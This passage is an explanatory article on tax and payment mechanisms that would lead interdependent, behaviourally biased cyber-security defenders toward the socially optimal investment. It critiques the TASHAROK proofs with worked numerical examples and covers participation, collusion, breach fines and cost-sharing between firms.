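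The regulator can find these prices without knowing everyone's losses by using a procedure that *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) describes for simpler security games. Each participant proposes an investment plan and a set of prices for the whole group. The regulator adopts the average of the plans, sets each participant's prices from two other participants' proposals, and adds a charge for disagreeing with a neighbour's plan. Participants can't lower their own prices by misreporting them, but the procedure needs at least three participants.

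### Who would join, and who would pay?

Two further requirements matter if the regulator has limited money and power. *Voluntary participation* means that every defender is at least as well off with the mechanism as without it. *Weak budget balance* means that the taxes add up to zero or more, so the regulator does not need outside money. The table shows how both requirements apply to the example.

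| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the mechanism | 121.3 | 2.2 | 123.5 |
| Expected loss at the social optimum | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| Highest tax the defender would accept | 104.9 | −14.2 | 90.7 |
| VCG tax | 12.8 | −104.9 | −92.1 |
| Externality tax | 41.0 | 41.0 | 82.1 |

Both defenders would join the VCG mechanism, but it would cost the regulator 92.1, slightly more than the reduction in expected loss. The Externality mechanism would bring in 82.1, but defender 2 would refuse to join. A simpler arrangement meets every requirement. Defender 1 pays 50 to defender 2 on condition that defender 2 protects the two routes.

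Such a deal always exists if "without the mechanism" means the original equilibrium, as it does in *TASHAROK*. The social optimum has the lowest total loss, so the defenders who gain from it can compensate those who lose. The regulator only has to know everyone's losses and be able to tie each defender's payment to what that defender does.

The abstract of *TASHAROK* states that no reliable tax-based mechanism can achieve the social optimum with a weakly balanced budget. Abdallah and colleagues prove this only for their two mechanisms, with one counterexample for each. The VCG counterexample is sound. Several defenders share two entry edges, and each defender's spending helps all the others, so the regulator has to pay every one of them.

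The counterexample for the Externality mechanism is weaker. More protection never raises anyone's expected loss, so the taxes in the formula above can't be negative. The deficit in the proof comes from subtracting an extra term for how much each defender would value a larger budget. But that term depends on the prices the regulator sets, and it is zero if the regulator charges the full marginal benefit.

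If participation is compulsory, a regulator can also remove any deficit with a fixed fee, since a fee that doesn't depend on investment leaves the incentives unchanged. A general impossibility result therefore has to assume that participation is voluntary.

Naghizadeh and Liu proved such a result for games in which each firm guards one point and chooses how much to spend. They use a different alternative to joining, in which one firm opts out while all the others stay in. The firm that opts out still benefits from the protection the others buy, so it has less reason to pay.

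One of the two proofs uses a star-shaped network, which we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose a supplier serves nine customers, and each of the ten firms would lose 100 in a successful attack. An attack is certain to succeed without protection, and its chance of success falls exponentially as protection increases, as is usual in these models. Each unit of protection costs 10. The supplier's spending protects all ten firms, but a customer's spending protects only that customer and the supplier.

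Without intervention, the supplier spends 23, and every firm has an expected loss of 10. At the social optimum, the supplier spends 46, and every firm's expected loss falls to 1. The supplier needs a payment of at least 14.0 to agree. The nine customers save 9 each, so together they could easily afford it. But if one customer opts out, the remaining firms still want the supplier to spend 45, and the expected loss of the customer who opted out is only 1.11. Each customer will therefore pay at most 0.11 to stay in, which leaves the regulator 13.0 short of the payment the supplier needs.

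The result rules out a guarantee for every network, but Naghizadeh and Liu found cases in which both mechanisms met all three requirements, because each firm's safety depended more on the others' spending than on its own. A firm that left could find that the others had stopped investing and that it had to protect itself at great expense.

### How bias changes the taxes

Abdallah and colleagues state that biased defenders pay more under both mechanisms. They support this with simulations for VCG and a theorem for the Externality mechanism. Under the theorem, a defender's tax rises as *α* falls if every edge's success probability is at most 1/*e* and the other defenders' investments are fixed.

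The theorem does not hold under these conditions. If a single edge protects an asset worth 100 and has 4 units invested in it, a rational defender would pay a tax of 7.3, and a biased defender with an *α* of 0.5 would pay 13.5. With 2 units, the rational defender would pay 27.1 and the biased one only 17.2, although the attack's success probability (0.14) is well below 1/*e*. The tax depends on how much the defender thinks a little more protection would help. The bias makes the defender overestimate that benefit when the success probability is close to 0, but underestimate it at 0.14.

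Abdallah and colleagues also found that more biased defenders would accept higher taxes, because their own plans are worse and they have more to gain from the optimum. This calculation uses true losses, which a biased defender misperceives. For example, in the earlier graph with two branches, the biased defender thinks their own plan is safer than any of the rational plans, so they would want compensation for switching.

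A large enough payment can still overcome most of the bias. On the two-entrance graph, suppose defender 2 has an *α* of 0.6, defender 1 spreads 1 unit evenly over the routes, and the VCG tax uses defender 1's true expected loss. Defender 2 would then leave only about 0.3 units on the last edge, and the total expected loss would be 33.2, compared with 75 without the tax and 32.8 at the optimum.

### Results on the four test systems

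Abdallah and colleagues compared the equilibrium with the social optimum on four of the systems from the *MORSHED* study, each with two defenders. The table gives the total expected loss for rational defenders and the factor by which the social optimum would reduce it.

| System | Equilibrium, *α* = 1 | Social optimum | Reduction, *α* = 1 | Reduction, *α* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER.1 | 173.4 | 173.4 | None | 3 times |
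| SCADA | 513.2 | 222.2 | 2.3 times | 180 times |
| E-commerce | 47.0 | 45.0 | 1.04 times | 450 times |
| Internet telephony | 184.1 | 110.2 | 1.7 times | 390 times |

Selfishness accounts for little of the loss in the last column. If computed advice made both e-commerce defenders rational, they would come within 5% of the optimum without any tax. In the SCADA system, taxes could still cut the loss by more than half after advice had removed the bias.

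The largest factors also depend on the settings. In the *MORSHED* simulations, the same bias multiplied the e-commerce loss by 18 rather than by hundreds. The *TASHAROK* simulations compute the optimum directly and assume that the taxes lead defenders to it, without modelling how a biased defender would respond to a tax.

The taxes followed the pattern of the two-defender example. On SCADA and the e-commerce system, the regulator paid both defenders under VCG and collected money from both under the Externality mechanism. On DER.1, neither defender's spending affected the other much, so the VCG taxes were zero. The Externality taxes on SCADA are plotted in millions of dollars, while no defender on any system would voluntarily pay more than $60,000. Multiplying by the loss a second time might explain part of this gap. A regulator who charged such taxes would have to make participation compulsory.

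Position in the graph also affects what a defender will pay. For a chain of *K* defenders who share a budget *B* equally, Abdallah and colleagues show that defender *i* will accept a tax of up to

*L*ᵢ × (exp(−*iB*/*K*) − exp(−*B*))

The first defender gains most from money on the first edge. The last already has the whole chain's protection and will pay nothing.

### What the regulator has to know and control

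Both mechanisms depend on an accurate attack graph, because the taxes are based on computed risks, not actual breaches. If the graph omits a route, the regulator will pay defenders to protect the wrong edges. But a regulator who misjudges probabilities can still help. In the earlier example of two biased defenders with several equilibria, a planner with the same bias cuts the loss at the worst equilibrium by a factor of 30, while a rational planner cuts it by a factor of 205.

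The regulator also needs to know what each asset is worth to its owner, and VCG gives each defender a reason to report this truthfully. Suppose defender 2 on the two-entrance graph claims a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, to get more money spent on the last edge. The regulator's new plan lowers defender 2's true expected loss by 11.2, but the payment defender 2 receives falls by 35.5.

VCG does not prevent collusion. If defender 1 doubles its reported loss to 400, the plan and defender 1's own tax stay the same, but the payment to defender 2 rises from 104.9 to 209.8. The two could agree to split the extra 104.9.

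A regulator that pays defenders to invest also needs proof that they have done so. A receipt for a firewall doesn't show that anyone has configured it properly, and a defender could relabel existing spending to earn a payment. The regulator would have to inspect individual edges, which could mean examining the internal networks of competing companies.

Finally, the regulator needs authority or money. Abdallah and colleagues suggest making participation a condition for security funding or business opportunities, and mention a Californian proposal for compulsory cyber insurance. A regulator with limited money may also find it hard to decide who should get it. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) shows that finding the best subsidies is computationally hard in two related kinds of game, one about maintaining components and the other about sharing costs. It proposes learning good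 subsidies from similar past games.

### Fines after a breach

In Purdue University's *As ransomware attacks increase, new algorithm may help prevent power blackouts*, Saurabh Bagchi, one of the researchers behind *TASHAROK*, says that regulators levy fines only after an incident and that these fines are unrelated to what operators invested. Such a fine can persuade a firm to spend more on security overall, but it may not improve how the firm divides a fixed budget.

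Suppose the regulator fines each defender on the two-entrance graph 200 if their own asset is breached. This doubles defender 2's loss from a breach, but their best defence is still to put all 4 units on the last edge. The fine would work if defender 2 also had to pay it when defender 1's asset was breached. Defender 2 would then count both losses and protect the routes, as under VCG.

This kind of liability doesn't require the regulator to estimate any probabilities. But investigators would have to trace how the intruder got in and decide who should have stopped them, and a small supplier might not be able to pay for the damage. If defender 1 received the money as full compensation, it would have no reason to protect its own asset. A biased defender might also misjudge the chance of having to pay, whereas a tax is a definite sum.

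### Sharing costs without a regulator

Firms can also pay one another directly, as in the deal where defender 1 pays 50 to defender 2. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan study when a network of firms could sustain such payments. In their model, a firm can pay to secure its own operations and to check what arrives from each unsecured partner. It is safe only if it does both. Otherwise it faces an expected penalty, which can include fines and damage to its reputation.

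Suppose that a firm pays 20 to secure its own operations and 4 to check a partner, and that firms A and B face penalties of 30 and 17. If each firm acts alone, A pays 24 to be safe, while B does nothing and accepts the penalty, for a total of 41. If both secure their operations, neither has to check the other, and the total is 40. B will agree if A contributes at least 3, and A will contribute up to the 4 it saves on checks. Under the sharing rule that Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan propose, A pays the full 4.

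They proved that a stable way to share the cost always exists if firms can't see the costs and security measures of firms they don't cooperate with. Each firm then assumes the worst about outsiders, so leaving the group means paying for every check again. If all this information is public, a firm that leaves can see which partners are secure and skip those checks. Free riding can then break up the group, much as in the example of the supplier and its customers. Requiring firms to disclose their security measures could therefore make voluntary cost-sharing harder.

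Their sharing rule needs payments only between direct partners, which suits supply chains where firms know little about their suppliers' suppliers. They tested how often the rule works on 50 real networks of alliances between food companies, drawing the costs at random 1,000 times for each network. It worked in 56.7% of cases. It did best on a star-shaped network (74.3%) and worst on two groups of six firms in which every firm was a partner of all the others in its group (2.6% and 4%).

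Those percentages depend on the simulated costs, and the model treats protection as all or nothing. On an attack graph, a payment would instead buy a gradual reduction in risk on particular edges, and the firm paying would need a way to check that its partner had strengthened them.
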